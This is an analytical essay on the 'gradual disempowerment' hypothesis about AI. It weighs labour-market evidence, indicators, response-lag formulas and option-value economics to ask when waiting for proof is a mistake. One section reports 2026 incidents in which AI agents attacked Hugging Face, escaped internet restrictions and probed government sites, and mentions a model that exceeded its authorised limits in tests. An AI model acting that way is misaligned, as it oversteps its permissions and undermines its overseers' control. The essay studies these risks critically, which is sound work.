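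The evidence on timing is mixed. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming notes that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have started the decline. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found a pattern in Census Bureau data that fits an immediate effect of ChatGPT on early-career hiring, along with some signs that the trends had changed around the start of the pandemic. An immediate effect is slightly suspicious, since most employers would have needed time to reorganize work around a new tool. But the gap in the payroll data kept widening until June 2026, which is hard to explain by a move to remote work that happened mostly in 2020 and 2021.

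Data on which companies actually use AI would help, and University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* calls for researchers to collect it. The financial firm Ramp and the workforce research company Revelio Labs have already examined AI adoption at more than 21,000 American firms, according to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026). They found that entry-level headcount grew by 12% in the two years after adoption at the companies investing most in AI. But the companies that can afford to spend heavily on AI may be the ones that were already growing, and they may grow partly by taking customers from rivals who then hire fewer juniors.

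Companies that order their staff back to the office would provide a cleaner test. If remote work caused the fall in junior hiring, these companies should start hiring juniors again even while they keep using AI. A return to the office should make little difference if AI was the cause. A mixed result is quite possible, because Deming suggests that remote work broke junior jobs into separate tasks that AI could then take over. Both explanations would then be partly right, and no statistical adjustment could neatly separate their effects.

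Even if economists settled whether AI is displacing young workers, they would not have settled whether humanity is losing its influence, because ordinary disruption also predicts some displacement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance that AI is displacing young workers by now is 80% under gradual disempowerment and 50% under ordinary disruption. Suppose also that the chance of seeing a gap like the one in the payroll data is 90% if AI is displacing them and 60% if it isn't, since remote work can also produce one. The gap is then 84% likely under gradual disempowerment and 75% likely under ordinary disruption. The ratio is 1.12, so seeing the gap raises the probability of gradual disempowerment from 10% to 11%. From the same 10%, proof that AI was displacing young workers would raise the probability to 15%, and proof that it was not would lower it to about 4%.

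### Indicators for the economy, culture and politics

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring people's influence more directly, but they leave open where the critical thresholds lie and do not list results that would show them to be wrong. The right-hand column below lists some possible ones. Each would count against gradual disempowerment only if AI could already do most work and was widely used, because the hypothesis does not predict much loss of influence before then.

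| Area | What to measure | What would count against the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of national income | It stays near 60% |
| Economy | AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour and capital | It levels off while still small |
| Economy | Major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes | Firms that keep people in charge do as well as firms that don't |
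| Economy | Spending by AI systems without supervision | Companies limit it without losing business to rivals |
| Economy | Wealth in AI-heavy industries compared with industries that rely on people | Industries that rely on people keep their share |
| Culture | Popular content that AI mostly creates | Audiences keep choosing human work when AI content is cheaper |
| Culture | How many people have relationships with AI, and how deep these are | Such people stay as involved with other people as before |
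| Culture | How ideas spread | Ideas that harm their followers still die out when AI writes and recommends most content |
| Culture | AI's ability to move people emotionally, persuade them and invent ideologies | Effects in experiments fade quickly and don't change behaviour outside them |
| Politics | Complexity of legislation | Citizens and legislators can still understand and challenge laws without AI |
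| Politics | AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces | Officials often overrule it and could still work without it |
| Politics | Whether elections and other democratic mechanisms change outcomes | Governments respond to voters as much as before, even when AI companies pay most of the tax |

Most of these indicators are weak evidence when they move in the alarming direction. AI would also write more of what people read under ordinary disruption, and legislation was growing more complex long before AI. Labour's share of income could fall because a few companies dominate their markets, or because machines become more valuable while voters continue to tax and redistribute the proceeds. Many of the indicators measure how much people use AI, not how much influence they have lost. A legislator who has AI draft a bill may still decide everything important in it.

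A combination of results could be much stronger evidence. Suppose labour's share of income fell steeply *and* governments stopped changing course when they lost elections or faced mass protests. If this combination had a 50% chance of appearing under gradual disempowerment and a 5% chance under ordinary disruption (these numbers are also invented), the ratio would be 10, and seeing it would raise the probability of gradual disempowerment from 10% to 53%. But by the time anyone saw it, voters might already have lost much of their ability to respond.

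Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how losses in one area affect the others, for example through AI's part in lobbying. Here the hypothesis makes the fairly distinctive prediction that rescuing people economically only moves the problem into politics. Evidence against it would be citizens who lived mainly on state payments but could still vote out governments and win larger payments from AI companies' profits.

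Another of their open questions is how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has a rough measure of this for work. It classifies conversations with Claude by whether people hand over a task or use Claude to help them do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined this with the payroll data and found that young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly hand tasks over, with no similar decline where they mainly ask for help. But Claude does the classifying, and conversations with a single company's model may not represent how employers use AI. People can also hand over tasks without losing influence. An accountant who lets AI sort her receipts, for example, may have more time to advise her clients.

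### Does relying on AI make people less powerful?

Researchers can study individuals more easily than whole societies. They can search chatbot conversations for people who let AI make personal decisions, or ask employees whether they could still do their jobs without it. Such dependence can matter a lot to that person, but it is weaker evidence about society, because in Kulveit and colleagues' account people lose influence mainly when institutions no longer need them. For example, a tenant who relies on a chatbot to write to her landlord may get her heating fixed sooner. Even people who had never used a chatbot would lose bargaining power if employers and governments stopped needing people's work and taxes.

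We would expect many people to rely on AI even if it caused only ordinary disruption. Many drivers can't find their way without satellite navigation, but they haven't lost their vote as a result. A survey finding that most workers depend on AI would therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1 unless it also showed that they had lost some ability to influence decisions.

Reliance matters more when many people depend on the same system. If a thousand voters each make their own mistakes about a tax proposal, many of the mistakes will cancel out, but if they all ask the same chatbot and it is wrong, they may all be wrong in the same direction. Reliance also matters more when the people who rely on AI have power over others, as judges and welfare officials do, because a formal right to overrule AI is little use to someone who can no longer tell when to use it.

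Governments could test directly whether relying on AI weakens human oversight. Each year, a welfare office might insert errors into a few AI recommendations, using practice cases so that no real claimant suffers, and count how many its staff catch. Suppose they caught 80% in 2026. If they still caught 80% in 2029, while using AI for far more of their work, that would be evidence against the worry. If they caught only 30%, the office would have found a loss of control that the usual statistics on employment and spending would not show, though it would still need to check whether staff had lost the skill to catch errors or just lacked the time.

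## Would proof of gradual disempowerment come too late to act on?

If a welfare office finds in 2029 that its staff no longer catch AI's errors, it can probably still retrain them. Whether a whole society would have time to respond depends on how fast the harm grows, how much of it people must see before they are convinced, and how long they then take to act.

### How much time would be left?

Suppose that a harm doubles every *D* years. People accept that it is real when it reaches level *d*, and nobody can reverse it once it reaches level *c*. Getting from *d* to *c* takes log₂(*c*/*d*) doublings, where log₂ of a number is how many times you must double 1 to reach it, so log₂(8) is 3. The response lag, *R*, is the time between accepting that the harm is real and having an effective measure in force. So:

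*time to spare = D × log₂(c/d) − R*

A negative answer means that the measure takes effect after the intervention window has closed.

We can measure the harm in units of noise, the typical size of the random errors in whatever indicator people are watching. Social scientists start to call a result statistically significant at roughly level 2, or twice the typical error, and particle physicists require level 5 to announce a discovery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm doubles every 3 years, becomes irreversible at level 8 and takes 4 years to respond to. If people accept that the harm is real at level 2, it will double twice more before becoming irreversible. That takes 6 years, so they have 2 to spare. If they accept it only at level 5, the harm becomes irreversible after growing another 60%, which takes about 2 years, so their response comes about 2 years too late.

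| Harm doubles every | People accept it at level | Time until the point of no return | Time to spare after a 4-year response lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2 | 6 years | 2 years |
| 3 years | 5 | 2 years | 2 years too late |
| 1 year | 2 | 2 years | 2 years too late |
| 1 year | 5 | 0.7 years | 3.3 years too late |

With a doubling time of 3 years and a standard of 5, proof arrives two years before the point of no return. Premise 3 of the argument against waiting, that decisive evidence comes after the window closes, is then false, but waiting for proof still fails. The argument doesn't need a premise that strong, because waiting fails whenever proof arrives less than one response lag before the window closes.

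When the harm doubles every year, a standard of 2 also fails. To have any time left to act, people would have to accept that the harm is real before it reaches level 0.5, which is half the size of the noise and too small to detect reliably. If the harm doubles every 3 years, that limit rises to about 3.2. Halving the standard always gains one doubling time, which is 3 years in the slower case but only 1 in the faster one. Cutting a year from the response lag gains a year in both cases. When a harm grows fast, people may therefore gain more by preparing a measure in advance than by arguing about how much evidence they need.

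A lower standard also causes more false alarms. If the random errors follow a bell curve, a harmless indicator will exceed level 2 by chance about 2.3% of the time, and level 5 about once in 3.5 million readings. Checking twelve such indicators every year for a decade would produce, on average, about three false alarms at level 2 and almost certainly none at level 5. A government that uses the lower standard needs a way to investigate an alarm before taking drastic action, and the investigation uses up some of the time gained.

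### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes smooth doubling, but a slow harm can jump. Suppose several governments hand their courts, police and welfare offices to the same AI system within a year, and the harm jumps from 1.5 to 6. With a doubling time of 3 years, only 1.2 years remain, and even people who use a standard of 2 are nearly 3 years late. A smaller jump might help them by making the harm obvious while they can still reverse it.

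Growth may also slow, as it often does when a technology runs out of new users. Suppose the harm starts out doubling every 3 years but follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve that levels off at 10. It then takes 6 years to get from level 5 to level 8, rather than the 2 it would take with steady doubling, and the strict standard leaves 2 years to spare. If the harm levels off at 7, it never becomes irreversible. These curves look much alike while the harm is small, so people can't reliably tell from early data how much time they have.

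The trend could reverse for a while if a recession made companies cut spending on AI or if voters elected a party that restricted it. This would give people more time, but it might also convince them that the problem had gone away. Even after the supposed point of no return, a society might still be able to rebuild an ability it had lost, though at great expense.

Better measurement helps the strict critic most. Averaging four independent readings halves the random error, so a critic who requires a signal five times the noise will accept that the harm is real one doubling earlier. If the harm doubles every 3 years, she is then convinced about a year before the deadline for acting, instead of 2 years after it. If it doubles every year, she is still more than 2 years late.

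*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) added gradual drift to simulated environments and recorded how often anomaly-detection software detected it. As the drift increased, each detector went abruptly from almost never detecting it to almost always detecting it. Within one family of detectors, the least sensitive settings needed about thirteen times as much drift as the most sensitive. Results from simulated robots don't establish anything about society, but they illustrate how a change that seems imperceptible to one observer may be plain to another with better instruments.

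More precise measurements can't resolve every dispute. Economists who disagree about whether AI or remote work has reduced junior hiring would still disagree if the payroll records were perfect, because they are arguing about what caused the gap. The formula also puts the harm on a single scale, but neither AI's capability nor people's control over it has an agreed measure of this kind, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They add that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. An indicator of delegation could therefore climb steadily without people coming any closer to a point of no return.

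### Could people respond as the problem unfolds?

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons to expect a late response, and both fit into the formula. If prosperity masks the loss, people acknowledge the harm only once it reaches a high level. If the loss also weakens the institutions needed to correct it, *R* grows with the harm. Suppose a response takes 4 years at level 2 and 6 years at level 5. The strict critic is then 4 years late rather than 2.

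"Gradual Disempowerment" describes several ways in which the lag could grow. Companies that profit from replacing people could spend some of their profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. A state with advanced surveillance might predict protests and stop them before they put pressure on the government. Restrictions on AI would reduce economic growth, so firms would look for ways to avoid them, and countries that adopted them might fall behind countries that did not. Effective measures would then need international agreement, which usually takes longer than a national law.

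Kulveit and colleagues compare humanity's possible future with the position of Indigenous peoples in North America to show how people can flourish while losing influence. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach wider audiences, but their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. The comparison supports the claim about weakened institutions better than the claim about masking, because Indigenous peoples know they are marginal but lack the power to change it.

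Tom Davidson thinks the slowness of gradual disempowerment is a reason to worry less about it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls rough notes after a couple of days' work, he contrasts it with an AI takeover or a coup, which may be too late to resist by the time the danger is obvious. He argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it as it develops, and that powerful AI will help them respond better than they could today. He concludes that most work on it can wait. He adds that if the harm became extreme, everyone would have a very strong incentive to solve it.

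Barnett and colleagues argue that engineers can fix problems as they appear. Davidson goes further and expects AI to speed up the repairs. If AI cut the response lag in the example from 4 years to 1, even the strict critic would have a year to spare. But the same AI could also speed up the harm. If it halved both the doubling time and the response lag, the critic would still be about 1 year late, instead of 2. AI would help the critic act in time only if it sped up the response more than the harm.

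Davidson mainly disagrees with the paper about who would lose power. If AI systems do what their owners want, he argues, people will go on owning capital, and AI can invest it for them. Governments can tax AI systems' income. The heads of a few leading states and companies could get honest advice from AI about where events are heading, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. He guesses that a future in which *everyone* loses power, even though AI does what it should, is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He finds it plausible, though, that most people could gradually lose their influence while a small elite kept its own. Most people would then still face the question of whether proof would come too late, and the problem would be harder because those with the power to respond would have the least reason to.

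Kulveit answered in the comments that being formally in charge is not the same as having power. Britain still collects taxes in the name of His Majesty, through an office whose predecessors date to about the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in how much those offices collected and could spend the money, but now they have almost no such power. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, Parliament overthrew James II, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered what had happened to others. If humans lost power in a similar way, there would be plenty of evidence before the end. The example seems to me to support the commenter's view that people would notice, but to give little evidence about whether noticing would save them.

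David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave a better example of that second point in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He said the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but still mostly missed out on the new wealth. However, nobody was trying to warn them of an irreversible loss, and most of them went on living very well, which may be why they did so little.

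Duvenaud and one of his co-authors on the paper also doubt that good advice from AI would be enough. Duvenaud wrote in the discussion under *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* that even AI representatives perfectly loyal to each person might fail to solve collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from restraint but each gains more by going ahead alone. The co-author told Davidson that a leader might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards, and that rivals would then have to accept similar deals to keep up. Kulveit complains in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that critics keep moving the task of preserving human influence elsewhere, for example from the economy to the state.

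Davidson tried to write the strongest version of the opposing case. In it, leaders fail to coordinate partly because they are in no danger of dying, and people choose AI that flatters them and treat warnings as attacks. He found this more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely. This version suggests that the strong incentive he relies on exists mainly under absolute disempowerment, when people are struggling to live. Under relative disempowerment, people are comfortable, and their incentive to act may stay weak until it is too late.

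Postponing research is also different from waiting for decisive evidence. Davidson agrees that the problem will deserve attention while it is happening, which could mean acting on modest signs. His advice is sensible if those signs appear early and people can still respond to them. Nobody has shown that either condition will hold, and someone must build the indicators before the process starts so that people can track it.

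### Does anyone know where the point of no return is?

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to put a date on gradual disempowerment. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect less visible dangers. Sahoo imagines a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), where AI systems choose what people see to hold their attention. Institutions then move money and experts from prevention to emergencies, and let AI make more decisions because human deliberation seems slow. Eventually nobody has the expertise to challenge AI's decisions.

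The model tracks an institution's capacity to contest AI's recommendations:

*capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − δ × share of decisions delegated − α if the capacity goes unused)*

Sahoo sets the loss from delegation at 8% a year and the loss from disuse at 9%. He reports that at these rates the institution crosses a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. It takes 40 to 50 years at rates of 3% and 2%, and 8 to 12 years when both rates are 15%.

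The rates come from Sahoo's reading of research on organisations and skills, and some of that reading is doubtful. He says people lose 10–20% of complex skills per month without practice, but cites a paper on short-term memory, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. He cites a 1989 book for an 8% annual loss of capability during the privatisation of British prisons, but Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992. He also uses a 10–15% monthly loss in people's ability to correct AI to support a similar yearly rate, although 10% a month compounds to about 72% a year. The true rates could be higher or lower than his, and these sources do little to narrow them down.

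Sahoo assumes a point of no return but never gives it a value, although the result depends heavily on it. If an institution delegates every decision from the start and never uses its own judgement, its capacity falls by 17% a year at his main rates. It would reach the point of no return in less than 4 years if that point is half the original capacity, or in about 25 years if it is 1%. Across his slow and fast rates, these two thresholds give a range of about 2 to 90 years, much wider than the published 8 to 50.

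Sahoo says that a threshold exists in all three of his scenarios and that ordinary safeguards, such as registers for contesting AI's decisions, only delay it. Both results follow from his equation, in which capacity can never rise. An institution that keeps losing capacity at a steady rate must eventually pass any threshold above zero, and slowing the loss only delays this. If the institution also trained enough people each year to restore 5% of its original capacity, its capacity would settle at about 29% and never fall to a threshold of, say, 10%. Whether institutions can rebuild capacity in this way is in dispute, but the equation assumes they cannot.

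Sahoo also offers historical evidence. By his classification, inflation-adjusted American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and did not recover when the economy did. This fits his account of crises, but it comes from one country and doesn't involve delegating decisions to AI. He says prevention fell from 86% to 52% of total federal spending, which can't be right, since the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. He acknowledges that the rates are very uncertain, that a single case is not enough and that real institutions can change abruptly.

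*The enrichment paradox* (2026) makes more cautious claims about a similar model, in which people lose abilities as AI becomes more capable and can't recover them past a critical point. It says that evidence supports the rates at which skills decay, but that the critical point is still a hypothesis. Recovery fails in the model because people relearn in proportion to the ability they still have, so those with almost none recover almost nothing. This may be true of a profession whose last teachers have retired but not of one that can hire teachers from abroad. Researchers could test the model's two predictions: abilities should drop suddenly once AI passes a certain level of performance, and they should return more slowly after people stop using AI than they disappeared. Until someone does, governments can't use either model to work out how long they have.

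### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, also objects to a missing route to recovery. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only positive feedback, in which each loss makes the next one worse. He says they leave out negative feedback, such as strikes, political movements and open conflict, which could slow or redirect the process. In their scenarios, he writes, society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition".

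Jedlička has many historical examples of opposition to draw on. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Opposition to AI already includes hunger strikes, union strikes and attempts to sabotage training data. Jedlička expects more of it, because many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising than their predecessors. He also expects the effects to differ between countries. The European Union may cope better than the United States because it protects workers more strongly, so a loss of influence in one place need not become global.

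Expectations about AI can matter as much as the technology. Jedlička compares them to a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it will fail. A prediction of disempowerment could instead prevent the outcome it describes, if enough people believe it and act. He calls the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI's development a "social singularity", and it could come before any decisive evidence. If he is right, the argument against waiting for proof matters somewhat less in practice, because people would not wait.

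Jedlička overstates what the scenarios leave out. Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and they discuss unions, protests and revolution. They answer that these will have lost much of their force by then. Duvenaud expects a great deal of political activity. He told 80,000 Hours that many citizens who depend on a state income might become full-time activists, since the only way to get ahead would be to persuade the government to pay their group more. The disagreement is therefore about whether resistance would work. Jedlička is right that the paper gives little detail on this, but his own examples don't settle the question. He admits that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and power looms remained in use.

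Jedlička also concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in charge, that the future might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out, and that some risks become clear only once they are deeply entrenched, as with fossil fuels and climate change. In the formula, backlash could slow the harm's growth or shorten the response lag, but a late backlash might do neither. He assigns no probabilities to these outcomes, so his paper adds possible futures without showing which is likely.

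### What the pauses of 2026 suggest

Leading AI companies did slow down in 2026, at least briefly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and by 18 August the company had announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It announced a broader pause in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traced this pause to an agent that had escaped its internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. The two reports disagree about which incident led to the pause, but both link it to a specific one.

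Evidence other than incidents also led to restraint. OpenAI shelved the planned release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and international cooperation. He wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry, which is a trend rather than an incident. But his appeal followed a summer of break-ins, so it is hard to know how people would have received it without them.

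These events support Jedlička's claim that people can change AI's course before a catastrophe. They also show that the response lag can be short, since about five weeks passed between the attack on Hugging Face and the announcement of the first pause, compared with the 4 years in the example. But one company controlled the training and could stop it, and it had an obvious fault to investigate. Workers' share of national income isn't under any single company's control, and nobody can pause its decline to investigate the cause.

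The reactions were also to AI that behaved badly, whereas gradual disempowerment could proceed with systems that do exactly what their owners ask. If societies respond mainly to break-ins and failed tests, they may become good at preventing those while missing a harm that causes neither. This is close to Sahoo's point about visible crises, which may be correct even though his model can't predict when the consequences would occur. The new attention to AI could help if outside evaluators also studied who was gaining and losing influence, but a break-in wouldn't prompt them to do that.

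People sometimes organise against a slow harm without such an incident. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, before anyone had proved that it would take their jobs, and they won limits on its use. They had a union and a contract to negotiate, and the studios still needed their scripts. Kulveit and colleagues expect workers to lose this kind of leverage, so the strike is good evidence that early resistance can work but weak evidence that it would work after that loss. The graduate with sixty failed applications has no employer to strike against, so she is already in a harder position than the writers were.

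## When is waiting for better evidence a mistake?

The strike cost Hollywood's writers almost five months of pay. Whether the AI part of their fight was worth it depends on how likely the threat was, how much they stood to lose, how much of that loss the limits on AI could prevent, and what they gave up to win those limits. We can judge any measure to reduce a slow harm the same way, and we need this benchmark to call a standard of evidence biased.

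### How likely does the harm have to be?

Let *p* be the probability that the harm is coming and *L* its size. A measure against it costs *K* and removes a share *e* of the harm. People who take the measure pay *K* for certain, and they save *eL* if the harm was real. Compared with never acting, they gain on average:

*peL − K*

This is positive, so acting now beats never acting, when:

*p > K / (eL)*

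Suppose the harm would cost 100, and a measure that costs 5 would remove 60% of it. (These numbers are invented, as are all others in this section without a named source.) The threshold for acting is a probability of 5/60, or 8.3%. If the probability of harm is 10%, the measure saves 6 on average and costs 5. Requiring 95% certainty would make sense only if the measure cost 57, which is 95% of the 60 it could save.

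The formula also shows that some apparent disputes about evidence are about the remedy. Governor Newsom objected to SB 1047, the California AI bill, largely because it covered the wrong models, so he was questioning *e* and *K* more than *p*. If our measure removed only 5% of the harm, the threshold would be 100%, so the measure would at best break even, and only if the harm were certain. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If they are right, *e* is negative, and stronger proof of the danger would make the restriction look worse.

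People who agree on the evidence can also disagree about *L*, and therefore about whether to act. Someone who finds relative disempowerment tolerable, because people would stay well off, might put the harm at 20 instead of 100, which would make her threshold 42%. If she and a neighbour who puts the harm at 100 both think its probability is 20%, she should oppose the measure and he should support it. If *L* is vast, the threshold falls almost to zero, which is a reason to distrust the formula when nobody can say how large the harm might be.

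This benchmark treats a 10% chance of losing 100 as being as bad as a certain loss of 10. A government that wanted extra protection against the worst outcome would act at a lower probability, and a government that gave special weight to people's freedom would require a higher probability. Either preference could justify moving the threshold some way from 8.3%, but only a very strong preference would raise it to 95%.

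### What is waiting worth?

Most critics want governments to act later if the evidence improves, so it is fairer to compare acting now with waiting than with never acting. Let *q* be the chance that, if the harm is real, decisive evidence arrives in time for the measure to work. For gradual disempowerment, *q* depends on how fast the harm grows and how quickly people respond, and no one has measured either.

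People who wait pay nothing unless the evidence arrives. If it does, they pay *K* and save *eL*. Compared with never acting, waiting is therefore worth:

*pq(eL − K)*

With the figures above, acting now is worth 60*p* − 5 on average and waiting is worth 55*pq*. If *p* is 5%, acting now loses 2, so waiting is better whatever *q* is. If *p* is 10%, acting now gains 1 and waiting gains 5.5*q*, so waiting is better if *q* is above 0.18. If *p* is 30%, acting now gains 13 and waiting gains 16.5*q*, so waiting is better only if *q* is above 0.79.

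When *q* is 0, waiting has the same value as never acting. This is true in the five-step argument, so the 8.3% threshold alone determines whether people should act.

Rearranging the two formulas gives the probability above which acting now beats waiting:

*p > K / ((1 − q)eL + qK)*

| Chance that proof of a real harm arrives in time | Acting now is best if the harm's probability is above |
|---|---|
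| 0% | 8.3% |
| 25% | 11% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 75% | 27% |
| 90% | 48% |
| 99% | 90% |

A 95% standard can therefore suit a measure costing only 5, but only if the evidence has about a 99.5% chance of arriving in time. Anyone who insists on that standard for such a measure must be very confident about the timing. Barnett and colleagues expect engineers to see problems and fix them along the way, but that prediction needs evidence as much as the warning about gradual disempowerment does. If they are right that *q* is high, they are also right to wait at a probability of 10%, even if they accept everything else in the case for gradual disempowerment.

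### What if late action works less well?

The calculation assumes that the measure works equally well whether taken early or late. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how far a similar action taken later could still bring similar benefits at similarly low risk. The writer thinks that delaying a good action often loses significant value, and that the chance to take anything like it may disappear.

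In our example, suppose the measure removes only 30% of the harm if people take it late, because companies have already reorganised around AI. Waiting is then worth 25*pq*. At a probability of 10%, *q* must be above 0.4, instead of 0.18, for waiting to be the better choice. At 30%, acting now is better even if proof is certain to arrive in time, since it gains 13 and waiting gains 7.5.

The calculation also assumes that people are never convinced of a harm that isn't real. This is nearly true if they wait for decisive evidence. If they accept weaker evidence, they will sometimes take a measure they don't need, but they will also catch more real harms in time. Suppose decisive evidence of a real harm has a 10% chance of arriving in time, and weaker evidence has a 60% chance. The weaker evidence also has a 10% chance of appearing when there is no harm. If the harm has a 10% chance of being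 real, waiting for decisive evidence is worth 0.55, acting now is worth 1, and waiting for the weaker evidence is worth 2.85.

The best policy in that case is to wait for evidence weaker than proof. Showing only that acting now beats waiting for proof, or only that waiting can beat acting now, would not identify this policy. At a probability of 30%, acting now is best again, with a gain of 13 compared with 9.55 for waiting for the weaker evidence.

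### Which mistake is harder to undo?

Economists have studied a similar problem in conservation for half a century. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people could either preserve or develop without yet knowing how valuable it would be if preserved. If people leave a forest standing, they can still clear it later, but they can't get the same forest back after clearing it.

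The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, works through a case of this kind. If people leave the forest standing for now and it proves valuable, keeping it brings 320 in total. If it proves nearly worthless, keeping it brings 60. Clearing it later brings 140 either way. To complete the example, suppose that the two outcomes are equally likely and that clearing the forest today would bring 200. A promise to preserve it for ever is worth 190 on average, so a comparison of clearing now with preserving for ever favours clearing. But people who leave it standing, find out its value and then choose can expect 230. The extra 30 over the next best choice is the option value, which is what they gain by keeping the choice open until they know more. (Environmental economists usually call it "quasi-option value", because they use the shorter term for something else.)

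The French economist Claude Henry reached a related conclusion in the same year: someone who expects to learn more before her next decision should choose a more reversible option today. He called this the irreversibility effect. Rauchs and Willinger found strong support for it in a laboratory experiment (*Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, 1996). This shows that people can follow Henry's advice in a simple setting, though governments may still ignore it.

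Option value favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, which may be either regulation or the lack of it. In the forest example, this means the developer has to wait. People who use option value to argue against regulating AI assume that regulation is hard to undo. Sometimes it is, but a welfare office that dismisses its experienced staff and hands their work to AI may also find it hard to go back. If the office postpones the change for a year, it can still make it the year after.

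Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, pointed out that pollution policy involves two opposing kinds of irreversibility. Lasting damage is a reason to act early, but sunk costs are a reason to wait. For example, a power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example in which the two effects are almost equally strong. A society emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year and can stop permanently at a sunk cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, that amount will change permanently to either $10 or $30, with equal probability. Stopping now would prevent an expected $2.5 billion of damage in present value, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test by $500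 million. Yet the society would gain $87 million more by waiting ten years and stopping only if the damage turned out to be high.

This assumes that about 2% of the pollutant disappears naturally each year. If only 1% does, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by $162 million. If the rate stays at 2% but the society can recover 90% of the policy's cost by repealing it after ten years, acting now is better by $98 million. So a moderate change in how long the damage lasts, or a large one in how reversible the policy is, can change the answer even when the probabilities stay the same.

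### Does more uncertainty favour waiting?

Suppose the damage in Pindyck's example will turn out to be $0 or $40 per ton, instead of $10 or $30. The average is the same, but the advantage of waiting rises from $87 million to $506 million. If the damage proves high, the society will adopt the policy in year ten anyway. Waiting helps because the society saves the $2 billion if the damage proves low, and the wider range makes the low outcome lower. Pindyck called this a "good news principle" because a wider range increases the advantage of waiting only through the good outcome.

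The principle depends on the policy still being available in year ten, so very large uncertainty, as with AI, is not by itself a strong argument for waiting. Suppose the policy might not be available, and that emissions would then continue forever. With damage of $10 or $30, waiting beats acting now only if the policy has more than about an 85% chance of still being available when the society needs it. With damage of $0 or $40, that chance need only exceed about 50%. The consequences of the bad outcome matter again because people may no longer be able to respond to it.

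In the 1998 model, a society can adopt the policy at any time, and the damage per ton drifts unpredictably instead of changing once. An ordinary cost-benefit test favours the policy as soon as the damage reaches $16 per ton. But if the damage typically varies by 20% a year, it is best to wait until it reaches $32, and if it varies by 40%, until it reaches almost $60. A later note, *A remark on R.S. Pindyck*, corrected the solution for cases in which damage rises with the square of the pollution, but confirmed the simpler solution that these figures use. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) had similarly found that, with reasonable figures, it can be best for a firm to wait until the benefits of an irreversible investment are twice its costs.

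These results support a stricter test than whether the benefits exceed the costs, but not one requiring anything like proof. If we required the expected benefits of our measure to be twice its cost, the threshold would rise from 8.3% to about 17%.

Pindyck's explanation for the higher threshold is that adopting a policy commits a society to a whole future of lower emissions, whereas waiting a little longer adds only a little more pollution. This reasoning may fail near a point of no return, where even a short wait could lose the chance to act at all. Pindyck thought it might be extreme to assume, as he had, that none of the policy's costs could be recovered, and that economists needed richer models to see what would happen without that assumption.

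There is little evidence on how large option value is in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the chance to learn more before committing was worth more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The survey was small, and neither study involved a point of no return for a whole society.

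### Should people do more now if they expect to learn?

Scientists will probably know much more about AI's effects in ten years. That may be a reason for governments to hold back until then, but Arrow, Fisher and Henry's work suggests that the prospect of learning can also be a reason for caution in the meantime.

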